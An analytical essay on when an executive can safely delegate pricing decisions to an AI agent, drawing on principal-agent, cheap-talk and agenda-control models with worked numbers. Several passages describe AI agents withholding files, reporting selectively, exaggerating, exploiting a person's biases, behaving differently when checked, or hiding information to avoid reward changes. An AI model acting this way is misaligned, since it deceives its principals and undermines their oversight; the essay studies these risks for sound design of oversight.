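Good pricing may depend on things nobody writes down, such as a store manager's sense of which customers are about to leave. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, accept that most knowledge work rests on tacit knowledge of this sort, but argue that AI systems now learn it from examples, much as people do, and store it in a form that machines can use but people can't read. If so, e = 1 becomes more plausible, but the executive is no better placed to judge the plan. The agent can act on what it has learned but can't give it to her in a form she could verify, so for her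 the information stays soft. The argument also covers only knowledge that left some trace in the examples, so an agent couldn't learn a manager's hunch that never affected a recorded sale.

An agent that learns from results may also know little about what nobody has tried. In the formal model of *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, AI agents choose business models from large catalogues, learn from the outcomes and settle into a self-confirming equilibrium, in which their predictions fit everything that happens but their beliefs about untried options go untested. A pricing agent that had never raised the price of coffee by more than 3% could forecast next quarter's sales very well and still be badly wrong about a 6% rise. It wouldn't be informed in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and nobody could tell this from its forecasting record.

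The executive can put some of what she knows about her own aims into instructions. The rest lowers α in the model, not e, because the agent knows what each plan would do but ranks the plans by the wrong standard.

In the workshop slides *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) separate prediction, which machines supply, from judgement, which people supply. A machine can tell with probability e whether a risky action would pay off. A person may notice a hidden benefit or a hidden cost in taking the risk. Without the machine, people play safe by default, so judgement helps when they notice a hidden benefit that makes the risk worthwhile. When the machine recommends the risky action, judgement helps when they notice a hidden cost. For the pricing plan, this suggests that an executive with a very well-informed agent should spend her limited checking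 time looking for harms that the agent's objective leaves out, rather than for a better plan.

The same slides contain an early sketch of "real machine authority". If a person's judgement gets worse the more kinds of situation she has to monitor, she may do best to leave some entirely to the machine and oversee the rest, presumably those where a hidden drawback or benefit would be large. Agrawal and colleagues use diagrams, without working out a full model, to explore how this division changes if prediction becomes cheaper or complex situations become more common. The person in the sketch resembles Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss, except that e is now a property of the technology, so her inattention saves her time but doesn't increase the agent's initiative.

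The objection to the model that I find hardest to answer is that an AI agent can always give an answer without always being informed. This objection would not apply in a human office.

 

Agrawal and colleagues allow for error by adding a separate probability that the machine's prediction is right. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the analyst admits when he has learned nothing. An AI agent may have no reason to do so, and then its recommendation is no longer a sign that it has found anything. If the agent is informed nine times out of ten and otherwise names a plan that loses the executive 2 on average, approving every recommendation brings the executive 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52, instead of the 0.80 from an agent that is always informed.

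She may not know which kind of agent she has. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that people who deploy an agent often have limited information about its abilities, especially in a new setting, and may find it hard to tell, even afterwards, whether it did the job well.

### What the agent's search depends on

Searching takes no effort from software, but somebody pays for the computing power. Ide and Talamàs model AI as a technology that turns computing power into agents, with a limited supply and a market price. For the executive, e then depends on a budget she sets. If she can buy either a complete search or none, she should buy it whenever it costs less than 0.56, the difference between 0.81 and the 0.25 she would get from her own checking alone. The more she plans to check, the less the search is worth to her, so the two are still substitutes. But she supplies both the effort to check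 and the money for the search, and there is no analyst whom her checking could discourage from searching.

Access can matter as much as budget, because an agent that can't see the supplier contracts won't learn the payoffs that depend on them, however long it runs. Conversely, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an "information gap" in which the agent draws on sources the principal never sees, such as a vendor's web page, and acts on information she would have rejected.

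Training could bring the analyst's problem back. If a developer rewards an agent only when people adopt its proposals, and subtracts a little for each step of the search, training would favour agents that, like the analyst, search less where people are likely to overrule them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also raise the possibility that a more advanced AI that predicts a change to its reward might withhold information to prevent it. So e = 1 is better understood as a limiting case than as a description of any particular agent.

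### Gans's AI strategist

So far, the agent has needed only one signature. Gans's paper is about an AI that has worked out what a whole organisation should do and still has to get its managers to do it. He calls the paper a thought experiment and imagines a system well beyond those of 2025. (He had looked at who should decide a single task in earlier work with Susan Athey and Kevin Bryan.)

Gans builds on a theory by Eric van den Steen, in which a strategy is the smallest set of choices that can guide all the others. In his version, a project consists of three decisions, each with its own manager. The company earns money when a decision is right in itself and also when it fits the other two. The strategist, human or AI, investigates one decision and forms an opinion, which is right with a probability he calls confidence. The manager has an opinion too.

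A strategist with control has its choice carried out. A strategist with only influence announces its choice, and the manager follows it with a probability that Gans calls agreement. Otherwise, the manager does what he thinks best.

| | Supply chain | Entering a new market |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI is right | 90% | 70% |
| Chance that the manager is right | 80% | 60% |
| Chance that the manager follows the AI | 85% | 40% |
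| Chance of the right decision if the AI has influence | 88.5% | 64% |
| Chance of the right decision if the AI has control | 90% | 70% |

The AI is ten percentage points better than the manager in both cases. Giving it control adds only 1.5 points in the supply chain, where the manager mostly follows its advice anyway, but 6 points in the new market. Control also does less to coordinate decisions when people already follow the AI's advice. Gans therefore concludes that an AI needs less formal authority where its analysis is most credible.

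(The last two rows use his formula for the chance of a correct decision. His later propositions value an accepted recommendation at the manager's confidence instead of the strategist's, which doesn't fit that formula and gives different amounts. The conclusion holds either way as long as better coordination is worth something.)

Gans expects giving an AI control to be most valuable when there is a moderate amount of data. With very little data, the AI has little to contribute even if it is in charge. With a lot of data, managers can see that its advice works and will follow it without being ordered to. He would therefore keep people in charge where judgement matters most, give AI formal control under human oversight in the middle range, and let it influence decisions through its advice where data is plentiful.

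This depends on Gans's assumption that AI is better with data and people are better at judgement. He says that this division in a sense "lacks foundation" and that he extrapolated it from familiar stereotypes. The division may also shift, because Csaszar (2026) argues in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable. That would move some decisions from Gans's judgement category to his data category.

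In a later revision, Gans reduces the model to two decisions and puts more weight on transparency. A transparent AI earns credibility and can guide people through influence, whereas an opaque one needs formal control for its expertise to be of much use. This distinction is harder to apply neatly to real decisions. In *AI as strategist*, an article for the winter 2026 issue of *Rotman Management*, Gans gives pricing thousands of products as a case where AI can win agreement through its results, but also suggests that a retail chain might give AI control over daily pricing.

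Unlike Aghion and Tirole's agent, Gans's AI strategist aims to maximise the revenue of the whole project. Its goals therefore never conflict with the company's, and managers can safely believe it as long as it is competent. If α is below one, believing the AI can also lead them to act on its mistaken priorities. Denying it formal authority then gives the company less protection the more managers trust it. In Gans's examples, a rule that the AI may only advise could change at most 15% of supply-chain decisions, compared with up to 60% of decisions about new markets.

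## When approving an unchecked proposal is reasonable

In the cases so far, a plan that didn't suit the executive mostly earned her nothing, so she risked little by approving whatever an informed agent proposed. But a bad price plan can do damage, because customers who leave over the price of coffee may do the rest of their shopping elsewhere too.

### When a bad plan loses money

Suppose the agent is always informed, and its plan is the one she would have chosen with probability α. In that case the plan earns her B, and otherwise it costs her L. If she signs without checking, she gets αB − (1 − α)L on average, and if she refuses, she gets nothing. So she should sign an unchecked plan only if

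α ≥ L/(B + L)

If L is zero, the threshold is zero and she always signs, as in Aghion and Tirole's main case. α has to be at least 0.5 if a bad plan loses as much as a good one earns, and at least 0.9 if it loses nine times as much.

Whether she can reasonably approve an agent's proposal unchecked therefore depends on the decision. An α of 0.85 is high enough for a price change that she can undo the next morning, because L is small, but too low for a decision that could lose nine times what it could gain. The threshold also depends on what happens if she refuses. If competitors are cutting their prices and keeping her old ones would cost her C, the threshold falls to (L − C)/(B + L). With B at 1, L at 9 and C at 2, an α of 0.7 is enough.

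If α is above the threshold, she should still do some checking. Her payoff is EB + (1 − E)[αB − (1 − α)L] − gP(E), and it is highest when

(1 − α)(B + L) = g′P(E)

The principal checks the agent's plan until the marginal cost of checking equals the chance that the plan is wrong for her, times the difference in payoff between the right plan and a wrong one. If the right plan earns her B = 1, a wrong plan loses her L = 9, the agent's plan is right for her with probability α = 0.95, and an amount of checking E costs E², then 0.05 × 10 = 2E, so E is 0.25. That is ten times as much checking as she would do if a wrong plan earned nothing.

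She still signs three plans out of four without knowing what they are worth, and a harmful one gets through in 3.75% of quarters. Her payoff is 0.56. If she refused everything she hadn't checked, her best choice would be to raise E to 0.5, which would give her only 0.25, so it is sensible here to accept occasionally signing a harmful plan. Below the threshold, she is right to refuse unchecked plans, and her payoff is 0.25 regardless of α because she is doing the agent's job herself.

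### Misjudging the agent

All this assumes she knows α. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, point out that the classic models of delegation make this assumption and that it is unrealistic for AI systems. The formulas above show how a wrong estimate of α affects her payoff.

| Loss from a bad plan | Her estimate of α | True α | Her checking E | Her payoff | Payoff with the right estimate |
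|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.512 | 0.563 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −2.81 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.563 |

When a bad plan earns nothing, even a huge overestimate loses her only about 9% of what she could have had. When bad plans lose money, an error of ten percentage points is enough to put her on the wrong side of the threshold and turn a profit into a loss. She can also lose by being too suspicious. In the last row, she turns away a good agent and gives up more than half of her payoff.

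In the first row, the mistake may also go unnoticed for a long time. With a checking probability of 0.025, she finds out what the plans are worth in one quarter out of 40, or once every ten years. Half of those checks would turn up a plan she'd have rejected, so she waits 20 years on average for the first warning, unless disappointing profits make her suspicious sooner. She checks so little because she is confident in the agent, and checking more would correct that confidence.

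### What a track record can establish

She can estimate α from past plans if somebody has worked out afterwards whether they served her. Plans that people merely approved don't count.

Suppose she has n such cases, all of them good. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of that record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual statistical standard, she can rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate she can't rule out is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Signing unchecked is reasonable only if the failure rate is at most B/(B + L), so she needs roughly 3(B + L)/B good cases. The exact numbers are slightly lower.

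| Loss from a bad plan, with B = 1 | α needed | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 14 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 29 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 299 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 2,995 |

Collecting 29 quarterly plans takes more than seven years, and collecting 299 takes about 75. If the plans are weekly, collecting 299 takes just under six years. With one failure, an α of 0.9 requires 46 cases instead of 29.

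This test is stricter than the approval rule requires. Her expected payoff depends only on her average estimate of α, so she doesn't have to rule out every lower value. If she starts by regarding all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, Bayes' rule puts her average at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n clean cases, which reaches 0.9 after eight. A failure in the ninth case would lower it to 0.82, and she would need nine more successes to return to 0.9. Unlike the figure of 29, the figure of eight depends on her initial beliefs, and a more suspicious executive would need more cases.

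Both calculations assume that past and future plans come from the same distribution. This is often wrong, most obviously when the kinds of decisions change. Suppose one future decision in ten is of a kind that the record doesn't cover, such as setting prices during a shortage. However long the record is, it can't rule out that the plans for all of those decisions will fail, which alone would make the overall failure rate 10%. When L is 9, that is the highest failure rate she can accept.

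An agent's track record is also weak evidence about rare, very large failures. Suppose each of an agent's plans gains the person approving it 1 if it succeeds, but one in 500 fails and loses her 999. Each plan then loses her 1 on average, so she should never approve one unchecked. Yet the agent has a 55% chance of getting through 300 plans without a failure, which would make its record look excellent.

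Errors can also be correlated, since an agent that has the wrong inflation forecast will use it in every store. If she checks 300 store plans from ten quarters, and the plans within each quarter succeed or fail together, she has in effect only ten independent cases. The upper bound on the failure rate is 26%, rather than the 1% she might have assumed.

People's biggest worry about AI agents is that an agent may behave differently when somebody is checking. If it does, its record on checked plans is no guide to the unchecked ones, and checking more plans in the same way doesn't help. The executive can reduce this risk by waiting until the agent has submitted its plans and then randomly choosing which ones to check. This works only if nothing else distinguishes the plans she will check. For instance, if she first tested the agent on old sales data, it might be able to tell that the prices it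 proposed would never be used in a shop.

### Trusting an agent with every decision

The approval threshold applies to one kind of decision. Letting the agent decide whatever comes up is a much stronger form of delegation. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) worked out what this requires when the agent, whom they call the expert, shares the principal's aims and differs only in what it believes.

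The principal doesn't know in advance what the agent's beliefs will be. She "values" the agent if, for every possible set of options, she expects its choice to do at least as well for her as any option she could pick herself. She "totally trusts" it if, for every quantity X and every number t, learning only that the agent's estimate of X is at least t would bring her own estimate to at least t:

𝔼π[X | 𝔼(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

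Here 𝔼π is her expectation and 𝔼 is the agent's. The theorem is that she values the agent if and only if she totally trusts it.

An example illustrates one half of the proof. Suppose that if the executive learned that the agent expects at least $100,000 from raising the price of coffee, she would expect only $80,000 herself. Suppose also that the agent can choose between the price rise and a guaranteed payment of just under $100,000. It chooses the price rise whenever its estimate is $100,000 or more, and in those cases she expects $80,000 when she could have had almost $100,000. She would do better to take the payment every time. So if she doesn't trust the agent in this way on even one quantity, there is a decision she should keep for herself.

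A principal can totally trust an agent without adopting its opinions. Suppose she thinks demand is equally likely to rise or fall, and she knows that the agent will be 90% confident of a rise if one is coming and 80% confident of a fall if one is coming. The agent is always closer to the truth than she is, so she would let it place any bet on demand. But if she learned that it was 90% confident of a rise, she would be certain of one, because it has that opinion only when demand is about to rise.

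For a principal to be safe approving every decision an agent makes, she has to trust its estimates of amounts as well as its probabilities. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possible outcomes in which the principal trusts all of the agent's probabilities, including its conditional ones, but would still be wrong to let it decide on a particular gamble. The gamble pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on the outcome. The agent will want to take it whichever of its possible opinions it turns out to have, while the principal expects to lose 0.26.

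They also prove that she totally trusts the agent's estimate of a quantity exactly when she expects it to be more accurate than her own by every reasonable measure of accuracy. Companies usually judge forecasts by a single score, such as average squared error, but an agent can beat the executive on that score and still be less accurate than she is in the range where her decision depends on the answer.

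The requirement is even stricter when the agent's aims can differ from hers. Suppose she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, and then strictly preferred one action to another. Herrmann and colleagues show that she can value delegating every decision only if the agent would always prefer that action too. An agent with an α of 0.95 fails this test, because the remaining disagreement matters in at least one possible decision.

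The proof assumes a very large range of possible actions and an ideally rational agent that is certain of its own beliefs and aims. Herrmann and colleagues argue that opaque AI systems, which aren't ideally rational, only make the problem harder. But no executive faces every possible decision, so I take the theorem mainly as a warning against inferring that an agent that handles prices well can handle anything, and less as an objection to delegation.

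### Trusting an agent with some decisions

*Local Trust*, a blog post that explains the same theory for a wider audience, uses the example of the US National Weather Service. You should probably rely on its forecasts when deciding whether to take an umbrella, but ignore any predictions it makes about Nvidia's share price. Total trust can likewise be limited to a subject. Dorst and colleagues proved that valuing an expert on a question implies totally trusting it on that question, but only conjectured the converse. It is therefore still open whether total trust on a subject always justifies handing over every decision on that subject.

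Even within the expert's subject, the principal may be able to improve on the expert's judgment. In another example from the post, you think there is a 40% chance of rain, and a forecaster called Alice is a better judge than you are. If you learn that she is at least 75% confident of rain, you become 75% confident. If you learn that she is exactly 75% confident, you become only 70% confident, because you know that she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would rather let Alice bet for you than bet on your own opinion, but you would do better still to hear her forecast and then bet. The pricing executive therefore has a reason to read the agent's forecasts before signing, even when she has no time to check them, provided she knows something about where they tend to go wrong.

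She often has to choose whether to delegate before she knows which decisions will come up. Herrmann and colleagues suggest comparing expected losses. She would list the gambles she is likely to face and how likely each is, then add up her expected losses from accepting bad ones and rejecting good ones, first if she decides and then if the agent does. If they face the same gambles, she should delegate when the agent's total is lower. Even a noticeably misaligned agent can have the lower total if it knows enough more than she does. This is the same trade-off as in the approval threshold, averaged over many decisions with different stakes.

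The agent may also have options that she lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. In their example, two people have the same beliefs and aims and open boxes only when they expect to gain. One can choose among three boxes and makes 0.67 per box on average. The other has access to two more, neither of which can lose money, and averages 1.9. The first person would gain by letting the second act for her, even for a fee of 1 per box. A pricing agent that can negotiate with thousands of suppliers at once might be worth using for the same reason. But it could also sign thousands of bad contracts, so L may grow along with B.

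### Adjusting delegation as evidence arrives

An executive could set the agent's authority once and leave it there, or she could change it as she learns more. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a rule for doing the latter. Each period, the organisation has a recommendation from the AI system and a reference recommendation from a process it has validated separately. It carries out a blend of the two:

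action = w × AI recommendation + (1 − w) × reference recommendation

Dixon writes α for the weight w, but here α already stands for congruence. If the agent proposes raising the price of coffee by 6%, the reference process would leave it unchanged, and w is 0.5, the price goes up by 3%. Blending suits prices and investment portfolios, but it makes no sense for a merger, because a company can't half buy another one.

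To set w, the organisation tracks how likely it thinks various conditions are. Suppose the market is either normal or in a price war, each condition has a 90% chance of continuing into the next week, and last week the organisation put the probability of a price war at 10%. Before seeing new evidence, it should raise that probability to 18%. This week's evidence from the AI system favours a price war by 60 to 40, and combining this with the 18% using Bayes' rule gives a probability of 25%.

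Dixon then calculates Belief-at-Risk by multiplying three things: how uncertain the organisation is, one plus a measure of how far its beliefs have just moved, and the loss it expects. If a price war would cause a loss of 1 and normal conditions no loss, Belief-at-Risk rises in this example from about 0.05 (assuming beliefs had been steady until then) to 0.22. The rule sets w to give the best long-run return after several penalties, one of which is proportional to w times Belief-at-Risk. The organisation therefore tends to move back towards the reference process when it becomes less certain.

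Dixon tested the rule on simulated investments, with 500 runs for each type of AI system. The figures are average annual growth rates.

| AI system | Reference process only | AI only | Dixon's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, and fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Dixon's rule gives up two to three percentage points of growth when the AI system is good and saves about eight when a fragile one fails. In a separate comparison with five simpler rules, it scored best for three of the four types of AI system. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that simply shrank towards the reference process did slightly better. The score penalises much the same things that Dixon's rule is designed to avoid, so the comparison favours it. On investment returns relative to risk, its average rank tied with that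 of a plain cut-off based on the AI's stated confidence.

The rule's main weakness for the executive's problem is that it tracks the state of the market and not the agent's aims. The AI system also supplies some of the evidence that determines how much weight it gets. Dixon's separate measure of reliability, based on past validation, helps but has all the limitations of a track record.

In Dixon's model, a change in the AI system's stated confidence has no effect on w if nothing else changes. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a theory paper, does use stated confidence, but allows that the agent may report it strategically. Suppose the agent is likely to succeed at 80% of decisions, and that an honest agent reports high confidence in exactly those, while a strategic one reports it every time. If the executive thinks the two types are equally likely, a confident report should raise her probability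 that the agent is likely to succeed at this decision from 80% to 89%. If she were certain the agent was honest, it would rise to 100%. The outcome is then evidence about both the agent's honesty and its ability, so she generally can't update her estimates of the two separately.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites earlier findings that a few visible errors can reduce people's trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify. An executive might avoid this by writing down her approval rule before the agent makes its first mistake.

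She could also learn by trial and error, delegating some decisions, making others herself and comparing the results. In preliminary simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, a standard algorithm for this tended to settle on the better choice. They add that such learning is less useful when the stakes are higher. With weekly coffee prices, a few bad weeks may be acceptable while she finds out what the agent can do. But if a single failure could bankrupt the company, she has to decide how far to trust the agent before she has seen it fail.

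## How the AI's reports and options shape the decision

So far we have assumed that the executive either knows what a plan is worth or doesn't. In practice, much of what she knows about a plan comes from the agent that proposes it. The pricing agent may begin with 40 million till receipts, a year of competitors' prices and thousands of customer complaints. It selects what looks relevant, summarises it, draws up a list of plans, recommends one and answers her questions. She has twenty minutes, so every step has to leave things out. If an awkward fact has a 90% chance of being kept at each of the four steps up to and including the recommendation, it reaches her only about two times in three.

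### From the record to the summary

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing conclusions from evidence and passing on the conclusions without the evidence. The recipient can't check the reasoning and has to judge the source instead. March and Simon saw this as a source of influence, because the rest of the organisation then plans around the conclusion as if it were a fact.

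Suppose the agent's analysis gives a 75% chance that customers will accept a 6% rise in the price of coffee, earning the company 1, and a 25% chance that many of them will leave, costing it 4. The agent writes in its summary that customers will probably accept the rise. This is true, but on average the rise loses 0.25, and the executive would turn it down if she saw the figures. Even if the agent's aims are the same as hers, it has made the decision for her by leaving out the 25% chance that many customers will leave.

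The agent can mislead her by reporting selectively, even when she can verify everything she receives. If it has results from ten store trials, four good and six bad, and reports only the good ones, she can check all four and find no mistakes. The six missing results are a warning if she knows there were ten trials, but otherwise the four successes look like strong evidence.

Andrew Pettigrew described a human case in *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972). A British company was choosing a supplier for a large computer system, and its directors knew little about computers. The manager in charge of the technical departments was the link between the board and the people who did, including the competing suppliers and his own staff, who disagreed about which supplier was best. He passed on information that favoured his preferred supplier and counted against its rivals. The board kept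 its formal authority throughout and chose the supplier he preferred.

They could at least have talked to the dissenting staff. If one AI agent does the work of the whole department, it may be the only one that has seen the six bad trials. But a company can store everything its agent reads, which it couldn't have done with the manager's phone calls.

The organisation that commissions an AI system also decides what goes into its reports, and more information isn't always better for the organisation. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* uses the example of Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child maltreatment and social workers decide about those below an automatic threshold. Suppose the county wants an investigation whenever the risk is at least 30%, but a social worker who finds investigations burdensome opens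 one only when the risk is at least 50%. If the score separates cases with a 40% risk from those with a 60% risk, he investigates only the 60% cases. If it puts equal numbers of both into one category with an average risk of 50%, he investigates them all, as the county wants. The paper proves that the most informative algorithm can be the wrong choice even when the principal can act on its prediction herself. A board that distrusted its pricing executive might have the same reason to give her a vaguer report.

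### When the agent gains from keeping her informed

Aghion and Tirole ask when a subordinate would want his boss to know more. In their extension of the model, he starts with preliminary information that would make her checking easier, such as which few of 50 plans deserve a look. He decides whether to share this, and then both of them investigate.

With the principal in charge, his payoff is Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gA(e). If her chance of being informed, E, rises slightly, the first term grows at the rate βb and the second shrinks at the rate eb. His effort changes too, but he had already chosen the effort that suited him best, so a small change in it makes no difference to his payoff. What remains is

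dUA/dE = (β − e)b

On average, he gets βb when she is informed and eb when she isn't, so he gains from helping her only if β is greater than e.

The human analyst in the worked example has a β of 0.8 and an e of 0.59, so he shares his preliminary information with the principal. An AI agent with the same β that is always informed (e = 1) withholds it, because it would be certain to get its way if the principal stayed uninformed. The table shows what happens when b is 1 for both agents and the preliminary information is a file that reduces the principal's disutility of checking by a quarter, from E² to 0.75E².

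| | Human analyst | Always-informed AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's payoff if it keeps the file | 0.428 | 0.980 |
| Agent's payoff if it hands the file over | 0.470 | 0.973 |
| Executive's payoff without the file | 0.541 | 0.810 |
| Executive's payoff with the file | 0.504 | 0.813 |

Each agent makes the choice that is worse for her. When the analyst hands over the file, she raises her checking from 0.26 to 0.42 and he cuts his initiative from 0.59 to 0.47. She loses more from his reduced initiative than she gains from easier checking. The AI agent withholds its file, although she would have gained from seeing it because the AI agent wouldn't have worked any less.

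In the table, she loses very little by this because a wrong plan merely earns her nothing. In the earlier case, where a wrong plan loses her 9 and α is 0.95, the same file would be worth 0.021 to her instead of 0.003.

If the agent holds formal authority, its gain from the principal being better informed is (1 − e)βb. This is never negative, because she can no longer overrule the agent and her knowledge is useful to it when it has found nothing. Aghion and Tirole conclude that putting an agent in charge can improve communication when the two parties' aims are far apart. For an agent that is always informed, the gain is zero, so it has no reason to hide the file or to make the effort of sending it.

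This argument holds only if the agent has a stake of its own. The private benefit b dropped out of the executive's payoff once the agent was always informed, but it matters here because if b is zero, so is (β − e)b, and the agent gains nothing by withholding. A stake could come from training. If a developer rewards an agent whenever its own top-ranked plan goes ahead, b is positive and the right-hand column applies. If the reward depends only on how well the outcome serves the executive, β is 1 and the agent never gains by withholding. Even if b is positive, the agent would have to learn in training that withholding works. The formula shows when an agent has an incentive to withhold, but it is not evidence that any particular system withholds information.

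### Advice that she can discount

An agent that can't hide information might still exaggerate. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), where an informed adviser can say anything without penalty and the decision-maker can't verify it.

Suppose the executive's ideal rise in the price of coffee is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 10%. The agent knows the exact figure, but its objective favours a rise one percentage point higher. If we treat the whole range as 1, this is a bias of 0.1. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the actual rise and its ideal rise.

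If she believed whatever the agent reported, the agent would do best to add a point to the true figure. She knows this and subtracts a point, so the agent does best to add two, and so on. She therefore can't rely on an exact report, but she can rely on a vague one. The agent can instead tell her only whether the best rise for her is below or above 3%, and she then chooses the middle of that range, 1.5% or 6.5%. When the best rise for her is exactly 3%, the agent would like 4%, which is 2.5 points from either choice. Below 3% it prefers that she choose 1.5%, and above 3% it prefers 6.5%, so it has no reason to lie.

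The agent can give more precise advice when the bias is smaller. It can distinguish N ranges only if 2N(N − 1) times the bias is less than 1, so a bias of 0.1 allows at most two.

Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares taking such advice with letting the adviser decide. The table gives the executive's average loss in each case. If she decides without any advice, she chooses 5% and her average loss is 0.083, whatever the bias.

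| Bias | Ranges the agent can distinguish | Loss if the agent advises | Loss if the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

With a bias of 0.1 of the range, the price is off by one point if the agent decides, and typically by about 1.8 points if it only advises her. In this version of the model, she does better to let the agent decide whenever its advice would be at all useful. She should decide alone only when the bias exceeds about 0.29 of the range. The range depends on what she already knows. If she were sure that the best rise lay between 4% and 7%, a one-point bias would be a third of the range, and she would do better to choose 5.5% herself.

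The earlier conclusion that she should keep formal authority over an AI agent and leave it unused doesn't apply here, because she can't leave it unused. If the agent proposed 7%, she would know that 6% was best for her and change it. The agent anticipates this when it reports, so she never gets the exact figure. With a bias of 0.1, having the last word leaves her 0.021 worse off unless she can commit to not using it.

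It also seems to contradict the idea that an uninformed principal approves whatever the agent proposes, but the options differ. Prices lie on a line, so a principal who knows that the agent leans towards high prices can adjust its advice downwards. Aghion and Tirole's projects have no such order. Knowing that the agent prefers project 17 doesn't tell her whether 16 or 18 would suit her better, and either might be a disaster. An executive is therefore likely to correct for the agent's bias when it recommends a single price, but to accept or refuse a plan with several hundred price changes as a whole.

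Discounting the agent's reports spoils the advice only if the agent adjusts them in response. If it instead always reports the price its objective ranks highest, a decision-maker who knows its bias can subtract one point and get exactly the price she wants.

An agent that learns how a person reacts to its reports is harder to correct. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, study an algorithm that influences a person's decisions only through its recommendations. In one example, a loan manager underestimates high probabilities. If the algorithm tells him that an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, he acts as if it were 67%, so the algorithm reports 94% to get him to act as if it were 80%. Xu and Dean show that, under fairly general assumptions, an algorithm can learn a person's habits from past decisions, even if all its earlier recommendations were truthful. Once the person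 realizes this and responds strategically, they are in the situation Crawford and Sobel describe, where the algorithm can convey only a range.

The algorithm in these examples corrects a biased person, but the same method would work for steering someone toward any chosen decision. A pricing agent trained on the executive's past changes to its proposals might learn to raise its proposed prices by the amount she usually cuts. Xu and Dean assume that the algorithm knows the ideal decision and that the person knows nothing it doesn't, so their results show the most that such an algorithm could achieve.

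Consulting another AI doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that an adviser that can predict what the other will recommend may shift its own advice in the opposite direction.

This also leaves the agent worse off by its own objective. With a bias of 0.1, its average loss is 0.041 when it advises, but would be 0.010 if it could report exactly and the executive believed it. Both sides would gain if the agent could credibly commit to honest reports. Human advisers find it difficult to make such a commitment, but a developer might be able to train a system to report honestly and let customers test it.

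### Which options reach her

An executive who knows what every plan is worth can still lose control if the agent decides which plans she can choose from. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled this kind of agenda control in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, officials who want a large budget propose a single spending figure to voters. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a fixed fallback level.

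In the coffee example, suppose the executive's best rise is 3%, the agent's objective favours 8%, and the price stays where it is if she rejects the proposal. She prefers any rise below 6% to no rise, because it is closer to 3% than zero is. So the agent proposes 5.9%, and she accepts. She ends up hardly better off than with no rise, although she had all the relevant information and could have rejected the proposal.

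The agent's power depends on how bad the fallback is for her.

| Price change if she rejects the proposal | Largest rise she would accept |
|---|---|
| 3% rise | 3% |
| 2% rise | 4% |
| No change | 6% |
| 2% cut | 8% |

In the last row, an agent that wants 8% gets 8%. An agent can therefore gain from her lack of alternatives without hiding anything. For example, it can submit its plan so late that refusing it would leave her with no plan for the quarter.

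More checking wouldn't help her here. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed principal can carry out any project she likes, whereas Romer and Rosenthal's voters can only accept or refuse. An approval screen with only "accept" and "refuse" buttons would put her in the voters' position. Adding options doesn't necessarily help either. If the agent offers 5.9%, 7% and 9%, she picks 5.9% and may feel she has chosen freely.

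She needs the right to amend the proposal. AI agents could make this right easier to use, because an agent might take minutes to rework several hundred prices around a 3% rise, while a team of analysts might take a week. But she has to know what to ask for. If every plan she has seen raises prices by at least 5.9%, she may not realise that a 3% rise was possible.

The way an agent describes the options can also affect the decision. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 1981) reports an experiment in which people chose between two programmes, one with a certain outcome and one a gamble, to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when told that 400 people would die. A pricing agent describing a plan must likewise choose between "keeps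 94% of coffee customers" and "loses 6%", and there may be no neutral wording.

### Recommendations that a model rarely gives

The limits that a vendor's training puts on a model also affect which plans reach the executive. Park calls the range of recommendations that a system can realistically produce its "behavioural feasible set". Formally, Park takes the probabilities with which a model picks each option under neutral wording, and assumes that prompts can move them only a limited distance. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. If a model normally picks one of two options with probability p, getting it to favour the other requires a distance of at least

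½ ln(1/(4p(1 − p)))

This is 0.51 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.99, so a model with a strong default is much harder to move away from it.

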